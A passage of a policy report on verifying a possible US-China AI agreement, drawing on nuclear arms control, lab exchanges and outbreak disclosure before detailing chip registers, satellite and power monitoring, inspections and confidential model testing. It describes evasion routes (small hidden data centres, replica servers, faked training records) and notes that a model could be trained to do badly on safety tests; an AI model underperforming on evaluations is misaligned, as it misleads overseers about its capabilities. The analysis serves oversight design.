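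The most senior discussion came on November 19, 2026, when Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits, inspections or dates and does not mention AI. Xi also called for regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms to prevent crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

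The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. This could signal flexibility, but the evidence is weak. Trump said the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, and in September Xi had still pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals.

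### How far the comparison with AI goes

The older agreements differ in what inspectors could count, who owned it and how long the diplomacy took.

| Agreement | What the checks covered | Main owners | Time from first talks to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Missile launchers | Governments | 3 years |
| Limit on nuclear tests | Size of each explosion | Governments | 16 years |
| INF Treaty | Missiles, launchers and their bases | Governments | 7 years |
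| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Governments and private firms | About 6 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, listed chemicals and plants | Governments and private firms | About 17 years |

Large data centres and advanced chips can be counted, somewhat like silos and missiles. Models are easy to copy, which makes them more like biological weapons. Countries might therefore comply with an agreement on chips that leaves much of what matters unlimited, as SALT I left warheads. If developers learned to do more with each chip, the permitted number of chips would allow steadily more powerful models.

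Private ownership has not prevented arms control inspections. Chinese chemical companies have received hundreds of them, and Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a missile factory in Utah that an American company owned. AI inspections would be harder, because inspectors don't yet have an equivalent of the list of substances that chemical inspectors look for, and the information they needed might be a company's most valuable secret. People who work for private companies can change jobs and talk about what they saw more easily than Pasechnik could, although China's travel approvals may now make that harder for its leading AI researchers.

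The comparison between arms control and AI is weakest on speed. The six years between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission did little harm because the radar was unfinished, but a secretly trained model might be useful as soon as training ended. The limit on nuclear tests took sixteen years to come into force, which is longer than large language models have existed. An AI agreement would need a way to update its limits without a new treaty. The SALT commission could settle technical details without one, but it didn't have to keep up with new weapons every few months.

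### The agreements that never happened

These cases probably make arms control look easier than it is. A successful agreement leaves a treaty text, inspection reports and negotiators' accounts. Talks that fail early may leave only a few classified cables, and if officials never made a proposal because they expected a refusal, historians can't study it.

Some failures are well documented. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered three at most. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspections, and continued testing underground.

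Undiscovered cheating also makes arms control look more successful than it was. If the Soviet bioweapons scientist Vladimir Pasechnik had not defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked successful for several more years. However, some cooperation needs no inspections and is easy to overlook for that reason. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any inspections. Both sides made large reductions, although the United States later questioned whether Russia had kept all its promises.

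The American–Soviet agreements also came when the two sides were roughly equal. Serious SALT negotiations began only as the Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles. China has about 600 warheads to America's 5,000 or more, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives that difference as a reason for Beijing to resist limits. China's AI models are much closer to America's, but it has far less computing power, so it might resist a freeze on chips for the same reason. Secretive states have reached agreements with much stronger rivals, as Iran did in 2015, but Iran accepted nearly all the limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. China would be very unlikely to sign anything so one-sided.

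## What scientific cooperation across political divides has shown

Contact between scientists from rival countries has often produced information that governments wanted and could not easily get otherwise. It has also built trust between the scientists, but when contact became a political problem, that trust rarely kept it going. Scientists have seldom brought about an agreement, although a few of their ideas have reached the leaders negotiating one.

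### Visits between weapons laboratories

In the 1980s Americans knew little about how China designed or guarded its nuclear weapons. Much of what they learned came through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. He visited Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, in 1978, and for the next 16 years he arranged visits in both directions. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a participant's account of these exchanges. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997.

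In the early 1980s Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which Los Alamos analysed. Five more Americans toured the site in 1990. Their hosts knew that only two were weapons scientists and that the other three had ties to foreign intelligence analysis. According to the American Foreign Service Association, what visitors learned about the rock and the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests.

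In February 1994 Yang brought a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, and a weapons scientist, Hu Side, to the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The visitors asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 tour, but the US Energy Department refused. Hu soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads, and in October he welcomed Hecker and four colleagues to its headquarters in Mianyang. Hecker found the scientists candid and their equipment primitive. China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week, which Hecker didn't know at the time.

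His hosts were more open about China's plans. In March, Du Xiangwan, a senior CAEP scientist, had told Hecker that China would sign the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but only after a few more tests of its own. China finished those tests and signed the treaty in 1996.

### What the joint programme did

The State Department approved a regular exchange in July 1994, and CAEP accepted the laboratories' proposal the next year. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, build trust and then move on to the safety of the weapons, but Washington restricted the programme to arms control, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and protecting nuclear material. A committee of officials from several agencies approved every topic. Each country paid its own costs, and at its peak the programme supported only about two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

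The main achievement of the U.S.-China lab-to-lab program was a demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, outside Beijing, in July 1998. It was meant to show Chinese officials how a nuclear site can keep thieves out and continuously track how much uranium or plutonium it holds. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, lists what each side contributed. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the nuclear material, and detectors that measure the material by counting the neutrons it gives off, so nobody has to open the containers. The Americans added sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries also wrote a handbook in English and Chinese.

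Another proposal that failed was the Americans' 1996 suggestion to record explosions at mines in both countries, so that seismologists could learn to tell them apart from nuclear tests. CAEP said the work was outside its responsibilities. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the recordings would help outsiders calculate how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable, given what the Americans had done with the rock from Lop Nur.

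The programme deserves little credit for the test ban treaty. American and Chinese positions looked irreconcilable when negotiations began in 1994 (Medeiros 2001), and both countries signed in 1996. But the joint workshops started only that year, and Du had predicted China's signature before the programme existed. The scientists may have had more effect on how China carried out its commitments. In August 1997, 18 CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours to a workshop in Beijing on how American laboratories help control nuclear exports. China issued new export rules that same week. The workshop came too late to shape the rules, but the people who would advise on enforcing them attended.

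### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee took up nuclear espionage only in October, about two months before its deadline. The public version of its report came out in May 1999. One chapter, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, says that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, and lists "extensive interactions with scientists" from the weapons laboratories among China's methods. Another passage, reproduced in *The Cox Report and the US* (Di Capua 1999), says that Chinese visits made it easier to target American weapons scientists.

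Some secrets had leaked. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document containing classified details of the W88, a modern American warhead for submarine missiles. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons work, though it thought China had used the information to improve its own designs rather than to copy American ones. No public evidence links the leak to the exchanges. The joint workshops began after the informant handed over the document, so they can't have been the source of the leak, but the dates don't rule out the earlier visits.

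Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) defend the programme in their assessment, *The Cox Committee Report*, and describe its precautions. Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. Americans going to China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterwards. Di Capua, who wrote this part of the assessment, worked at Livermore, and the assessment's editor had once run that laboratory. Both had an interest in clearing the exchanges, but the Cox committee did not discuss these precautions.

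By then the accusations had become a national scandal. In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but points out that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

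China broke off the exchanges. In February 1999, after the first of the committee's conclusions became public, Chinese institutes began postponing visits and projects. Sha Zukang, China's top arms control diplomat, cancelled a trip to Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's visit to an American weapons laboratory would make matters worse. The two sides had recently been planning joint work on detecting nuclear tests and on verifying a halt to the production of bomb material.

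Five years later, Hu told Hecker that CAEP wanted to resume. General Qian first required a letter from the US government saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was willing to write "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian insisted on both, partly because many people in China had believed the Cox Report too, and thought their own weapons scientists had copied the Americans. In 2014, Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear forces, was still arguing for a restart, beginning with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

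Cooperation with China's civilian institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Americans helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. A nuclear security training centre that the two countries planned together opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes China's military sites benefited indirectly, but the Americans had lost the contacts who could have told them whether this was so.

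Hecker also thinks that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and did research than in any particular secret. CAEP later rebuilt itself on the American model. He offers this as a reply to people who credit China's progress to theft. It also points to a drawback of the exchanges, because a rival that learns how to run a better weapons laboratory may gain more than one that steals a blueprint, and no classification rule would prevent that learning.

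### Why the Russian programme went further

American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian laboratories were running out of money, and Americans feared that someone would steal or sell bomb material. Under an agreement that laboratory directors signed in January 1993, scientists from both countries inspected Russian sites for weaknesses and improved the security systems. The Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* says they had early success at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and at VNIIEF, the laboratory that designed the first Soviet bomb. They then moved to naval and missile-force sites where Russia stored warheads. Los Alamos and VNIIEF alone produced more than 400 research papers.

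Hecker (2023) writes in *Epilogue* that no Russian nuclear weapon was stolen or sold, and that losses of nuclear material were minimal. Cooperation probably contributed to this, though Russian guards and luck may have helped too. Progress was slow, and after 13 years and more than a billion dollars, less than half of the vulnerable material had adequate protection.

Money accounts for much of the difference between the Russian and Chinese programmes. Russian institutes were very short of money, so American contracts gave them a strong reason to open up, whereas the Chinese programme sent no money to China. The danger was also easier to see in Russia. Hecker went to China in 1994 expecting something like the Russian turmoil and found poor security but no collapse. The Russians had also built more warheads than the Americans and carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with about 45 by China.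 Russians and Americans therefore met as equals and both expected to learn something, while American officials dealing with China mostly saw what the Chinese could learn from the United States.

The Russian scientists had also been free to begin with basic physics, as Hecker had wanted to do in China, and most had lived through decades of arms control talks. Hecker's *Nuclear cooperation essential* quotes Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister, as saying that the two countries' nuclear scientists "were doomed to work on these things together". Even so, most of their cooperation ended after relations worsened. In late 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, Moscow told Washington it would end most of the joint security work.

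### Scientists carrying ideas

Members of the Pugwash conferences have claimed a larger influence, saying they gave governments some of the ideas behind arms control. The first conference, held in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957, brought together 22 scientists and other scholars, including Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960 and returned in 1985. In 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat.

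In at least one case, the written record shows that a proposal from a scientific meeting reached a head of government. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that could detect nuclear tests without foreign staff. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy and offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The idea did not settle the dispute over inspections that prevented a full test ban.

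The evidence is weaker for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. American physicists argued at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964 that such defences would only make the United States and the Soviet Union build more missiles. Several participants later recalled that these conversations helped change minds in Moscow. Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for this in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history that draws on Soviet records and interviews. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when the American defence secretary put it to him in person in 1967. By the time his government agreed to limits, it also had to worry about a large American defence system. The scientists had probably made the argument familiar, but that doesn't show it would have prevailed without the American system.

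Less is known about Pugwash's influence in China. Du Xiangwan, who predicted that China would sign the test ban, had represented China at Pugwash seminars in Beijing, and in 1996 he published a book on the science of arms control. Di Capua suspects the book was meant to prepare China's negotiators. If so, Du's case shows how unofficial contact can train the few people a government will later turn to for advice, even when it doesn't change any policy directly.

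After the laboratory exchanges ended, Hecker ran workshops for American and Chinese nuclear experts through Stanford University. They compared notes on North Korea's nuclear programme, which Hecker had visited and most of the Chinese experts had not, and both sides reported back to their governments. After 2013, Beijing restricted its participants' foreign travel so tightly that nearly all the workshops had to take place in China. AI researchers from the two countries now hold similar meetings, and China's newer travel approval rules could affect them in the same way.

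### When doctors know and the state won't say

Nuclear scientists usually needed permission to talk to foreigners, whereas doctors in an outbreak may have the important facts before any official has decided what to do with them.

The first known patient with SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, fell ill in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. By late January, experts there had written a report on the disease. Yanzhong Huang, in a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), writes that the report went out marked "top secret". Under the state secrets rules, an outbreak stayed secret until the health ministry or a body it authorised announced it. China reported 305 cases to the World Health Organization (WHO) on February 11. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the virus and carried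 it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

Some of the silence came from scientists. Military researchers in Beijing saw a coronavirus under the microscope in late February but hesitated to contradict a senior colleague who had blamed a bacterium, as Martin Enserink reported in *Science* that July. Foreign laboratories identified the virus a few weeks later.

In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that one Beijing hospital had 60 SARS patients, when the health ministry was admitting to 12 in the whole city. On April 20 the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the city's official count from 37 to 339. SARS killed 774 people worldwide, according to the WHO.

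China had probably not broken the International Health Regulations, because they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Countries revised the regulations in 2005, and a government must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might become an international emergency. The WHO can also act on information from doctors or the press and ask the government to confirm it, so a doctor like Jiang no longer has to wait for his ministry to report it. But the WHO can't enter a country without its consent or punish one that fails to report.

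The new rules helped when COVID-19 appeared. According to the WHO's timeline, its staff spotted a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website on December 31, 2019. They asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on January 3.

On January 3, 2020, China's health commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the new coronavirus without permission. Two days later Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished sequencing its genome and informed the authorities. On January 11 Zhang let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, post the sequence online. The official Chinese release followed within about a day, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design within days of getting the sequence, and the first volunteer received a dose on March 16, as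 Kizzmekia Corbett and colleagues reported in *Nature* later that year.

China's later disclosures were more limited. A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021, and the organisation's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data. In 2023 foreign scientists found genetic data from the Wuhan market where many early patients had worked or shopped. Chinese researchers had put the data in an international database, but it became unavailable soon after the foreign scientists contacted them. Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues analysed the data in *Cell* in 2024 and found traces of raccoon dogs and other wild animals at stalls where swabs had also picked up the virus. This would be expected if infected animals had been on sale there, but it doesn't prove that any were infected.

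In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the origins of COVID-19 found that most of the available evidence pointed to natural spread from animals. It couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the records needed to investigate one. The group also lacked hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. China's government said in a white paper two months earlier that it had shared information promptly and openly. The missing records don't show which explanation is right, since officials might withhold them to hide an accident or merely to avoid blame.

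The United States had meanwhile given up one of its own sources of information inside China's disease control agency. Reuters reported in March 2020 that an American epidemiologist who worked there had left in July 2019, when the US government eliminated her post.

After a serious incident, engineers at an AI company might be in Zhang's position, with information that foreigners need and no permission to share it. They could rely less on outsiders discovering the problem, because patients in an epidemic eventually appear in other countries' hospitals, while a failure inside a company's own network might never become visible abroad.

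### The science and technology agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the main agreement on scientific cooperation between the United States and China in January 1979, and later governments kept renewing it. Under the agreement, American and Chinese researchers followed almost 250,000 women in China in the 1990s and found that taking folic acid around the time of conception greatly reduced serious birth defects such as spina bifida.

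By 2023 many Republicans in Congress wanted to let the agreement expire, arguing that it helped China's military. The Biden administration extended it twice, by six months each time, and it lapsed in August 2024 while negotiations continued. On December 13, 2024, the two governments signed a protocol that amended and extended it for five years from the date it had lapsed.

The new version is narrower. According to the State Department, it covers only basic research between government agencies and does not support the development of "critical and emerging technologies". The US government counts AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among these. The protocol also added rules on researchers' safety, sharing data in both directions, and settling disputes.

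The agreement is due to run until August 2029, but it has little political support in Washington. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting research partnerships feed China's military, and Hecker says it sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report". Universities and private researchers can still work with Chinese colleagues on AI safety where export rules and their own institutions allow it. The two governments would probably need a separate agreement for their AI testing institutes to develop safety tests together.

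## How compliance could be checked without opening the laboratories

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may start a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP without notifying the other government and carrying out agreed safety tests. No released Chinese model had reached that scale by October 2026, so the rule would probably affect American developers first.

Governments could check this rule without reading a company's code, but the company would have to report its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly at the American research institute RAND, starts from such declarations. Every organisation with thousands of AI chips would state in confidence which chips it owns and what it uses them for. The other government would then need to confirm four things:

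- The chips did the work that the company declared.
- That work followed the rule, including the tests.
- The declared data centres did no other large job on the side.
- No large data centres are missing from the declarations.

Anyone who wanted to cheat would choose the violation that the checks were least likely to catch. If the checks caught nine in ten false declarations but only one in five hidden data centres, a cheat would hide a data centre.

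### What a training run looks like from outside

The number of chips a run needs depends on how fast they work and how long the run lasts:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

About 32,000 chips draw 45 MW, at 1.4 kW per chip including its share of the servers and cooling. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a hundredth of that, or about 320 chips and 0.45 MW.

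Satellites could probably find a site for the larger run but not the smaller one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly 1 kW each. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or big chillers, which stand out on a fairly small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container, so the smaller run would need four containers.

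The 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis of public images, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, or they may do worse when someone is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000 chips of the larger run.

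A violator could also train the model more slowly. A site just under 10 MW would hold about 7,000 of the chips in this example and take 13 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The other side would have more time to find the site, and the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

Electricity records can help identify data centres where a utility or government will share them, because data centres draw a lot of power day and night. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to check individually. At 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. Satellite and power monitoring are available now and expose little beyond a site's location and size, but they can't show what the chips are computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no published study of how often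 other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, is mistaken for AI training in power readings.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could register each new chip at the plant and track it until it is destroyed. The register would show who has how much computing power and where. An enemy could use it to choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk by telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

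A register could be ready within a year, but adding chips that companies have already sold would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the chips in the example, they could carry out about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, or 3,000 runs of 10²⁴.

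Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2.

A reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 500 km away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer. The method gives only a rough location.

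Estimates of when it will be ready differ. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list it among the tools export officials could use within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. The longer estimate assumes a more capable opponent. Each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key. Most smugglers couldn't extract that key, but a government might, and it could then make a different chip answer in the original's place.

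### Visiting the data centre

Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the register. They don't have to check every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing or fake, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one chip in ten is missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 30 have a 96% chance of discovering it. They would need to check about 300 for a similar chance if only one in a hundred were missing. Their visits would expose the building's layout and perhaps how the company connects its machines, but they wouldn't need to see any code. Inspections could start within a year if governments allowed them.

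Checking serial numbers is not enough. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the men allegedly prepared for an inspection by putting serial-number stickers on replica servers that didn't work, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to check that the equipment runs and that the people showing them around are who they claim to be.

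Inspectors can also check how a site's chips are connected. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips is enough to answer users' questions. A company could divide its chips into groups of 128 with only slow connections between them, and let inspectors monitor the cables with cameras. This would be good evidence that the site wasn't doing a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this arrangement as feasible within a year. But the slow connections could interfere with image and video services, and developers are getting better at training models across distant sites.

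### Checking the work without reading the code

A company that declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP might be doing a larger one, or a second one it hasn't declared. One way to check is to calculate how much work the chips could have done and how much of that the declared work accounts for. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips in the example can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The checks would have to account for two-thirds of that capacity to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 99.7% of it to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

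That much precision is probably not achievable. Developers often have chips repeat calculations to save memory, so a run honestly declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. This kind of accounting could therefore work for the sample rule but not for a much lower limit.

Evidence of compliance could come from outside the chips. Power meters and similar sensors are simple and reveal little sensitive information, but they are imprecise. Devices on the network cables could record a random sample of the data that passes between machines. This would provide more evidence but expose more sensitive information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole group of machines and the outside world, though its method doesn't cover undeclared chips.

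Inspectors could then repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the declared training run and check whether the results match. They would need the company's code and data, so they would work in a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting government would supply and operate the computers, and the company or its government would guard the building and control what information left it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this is one to five years away. A dishonest company might invent training records that pass the test, and researchers haven't fully solved that problem.

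The most precise records would come from the chips, which could sign a certificate for every job they run. But the US government would have to trust Huawei's chips, and the Chinese government Nvidia's. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of chips from several leading companies. If today's chips had flaws that software couldn't fix, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

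### Testing the model and returning only the result

The sample rule also requires safety tests. Because the new model doesn't exist when its training starts, the tests would have to cover the developer's best existing model first, then unfinished versions of the new model at agreed points.

A technique called confidential computing could keep both sides' secrets during the tests. Both sides first read and approve the program that will run the tests. The developer then supplies an encrypted model, and the other government supplies encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts the model and questions only for that program, runs the tests and signs the result. If the result is only a pass or a fail, each test reveals at most one bit. Twenty tests would reveal at most 20 bits, while Kimi K3's weights contain about 12 trillion.

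The chip can also compute a digital fingerprint of the model, which lets the other government confirm later that the company is still using the model that was tested. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy group. In late 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that a version suitable for agreements between states was one to four years away. Nvidia's version then worked on only one chip at a time and wasn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks.

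The signature proves only that a particular model gave particular answers, so a secure test can still understate what the model can do. A developer might train the model to do badly on questions about weapons, or the testers might not know how to bring out its full abilities.

### Asking the people who do the work

Many people know about a large training run. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and the paper on Google's Gemini lists 1,254, and those lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them did. For a secret team of 20, the chance would be only 18%. Employees don't decide independently, though, and a government that planned to cheat would choose people it considered loyal. If AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people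 would know about a run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet inspectors regularly in private. Interviews could also reveal inconsistencies between the accounts of employees who don't intend to disclose anything. Both sides would have to agree on a narrow list of questions, or the interviews could be used to collect trade secrets. Governments could begin soon, because none of this needs new technology.

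The practical difficulty is protecting the people who talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes interviews in neutral countries and guarantees of asylum, but Chinese AI staff who need official permission to travel would have to get it from the government being inspected. American employees have more legal protection, though some American AI companies have also tried to silence whistleblowers.

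Each government would also keep using its spies, who don't need the other side's cooperation. Their findings are hard to share without exposing how they got them.

### How ready the tools are

The times in this table are estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The last column shows how well each tool would work against a state trying to cheat, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

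| Tool | Time until usable | Against a determined state |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Under 1 year for a register | Useful, but existing chips are a problem |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | A supplement to other tools |
| Recognising training from power use and similar readings | Under 2 years | A supplement; too coarse alone |
| Repeating parts of a run | 1–5 years | Promising, with unsolved problems |
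| Secure processors on or beside the chips | 2–5 years | A cheat could get around them without much more research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Under 1 year | Available soon, but effectiveness unclear |

The two reports disagree about how much could be verified soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could probably check many kinds of agreement very soon if they needed to, because physical access can replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed to read the code don't need a special chip to find out what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious. It expects only the methods that rely on people to offer some assurance soon, and treats inspections for hidden sites as a supplement because a determined state could evade them.

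The cautious view seems closer to what China and the United States could use. Relying on access instead of technology means showing more to a rival, which could cause an agreement to fail. The time estimates also date from November 2024, and progress since then looks slow. In April 2026, Ansari still listed chips that count their own calculations among ideas without a working prototype.

### From a suspicion to a response

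Suppose a satellite finds an undeclared 45 MW site, and its owner says it mines cryptocurrency. This could easily be true, since the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW. The owner could prove it quickly, because anyone can check a miner's results. If the owner refused, the other government could ask for an explanation, then a visit, then closer monitoring of the site. If doubts remained, it could demand that the site shut down temporarily, or impose a limited penalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar series of steps for ambiguous findings.

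Each step would need a deadline. If it took 60 days to arrange a visit, a 90-day training run would be two-thirds finished when the inspectors arrived. The agreement would also need rules for deciding who was at fault. One option is to require governments and cloud companies to report violations they could reasonably have noticed, so that failing to report would count against them.

### Applying the tools to China

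Chips made in China are the largest gap in any system based on American export records. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants, and China would presumably ask for the same at plants that supply American companies. If the Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, runs on them would be slightly easier to detect by satellite. At twice the power, the 45 MW run would need 90 MW. Monitoring devices outside the chips suit Chinese-made chips better than features inside them, because the two countries could design the devices together and each could take samples apart.

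A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that it had broken American law, and might lose the chips or be blacklisted. An agreement would probably have to let owners declare them without penalty, which American officials might see as rewarding smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks on exported chips could test the tools for a later agreement. That makes technical sense, but Chinese officials who first encountered these tools as a way to enforce American sanctions might not want them in a treaty.

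Computing power rented abroad is easier to check. Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from these records with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a training run among several providers, none of which would see the total, so the countries that host the data centres would have to take part and combine their records. China would want the same information about American companies.

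The rule would do nothing about models that Chinese companies have already released. Anyone can download them and train them further, usually with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Foreign governments can at least test these models without inspectors or secure chips.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, have drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition of countries and sit on its governing council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

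Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would forbid training a new model on that scale. A run at the limit would need only the 320 chips of the earlier example, far too few to find from space. The draft therefore relies on tracking chips. Under its terms, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed used here, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit, though they would pass 10²² FLOP in under three weeks.

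The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they allow developers to do more with the same computing power. Inspectors would check for such research mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to cooperate could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if it had to.

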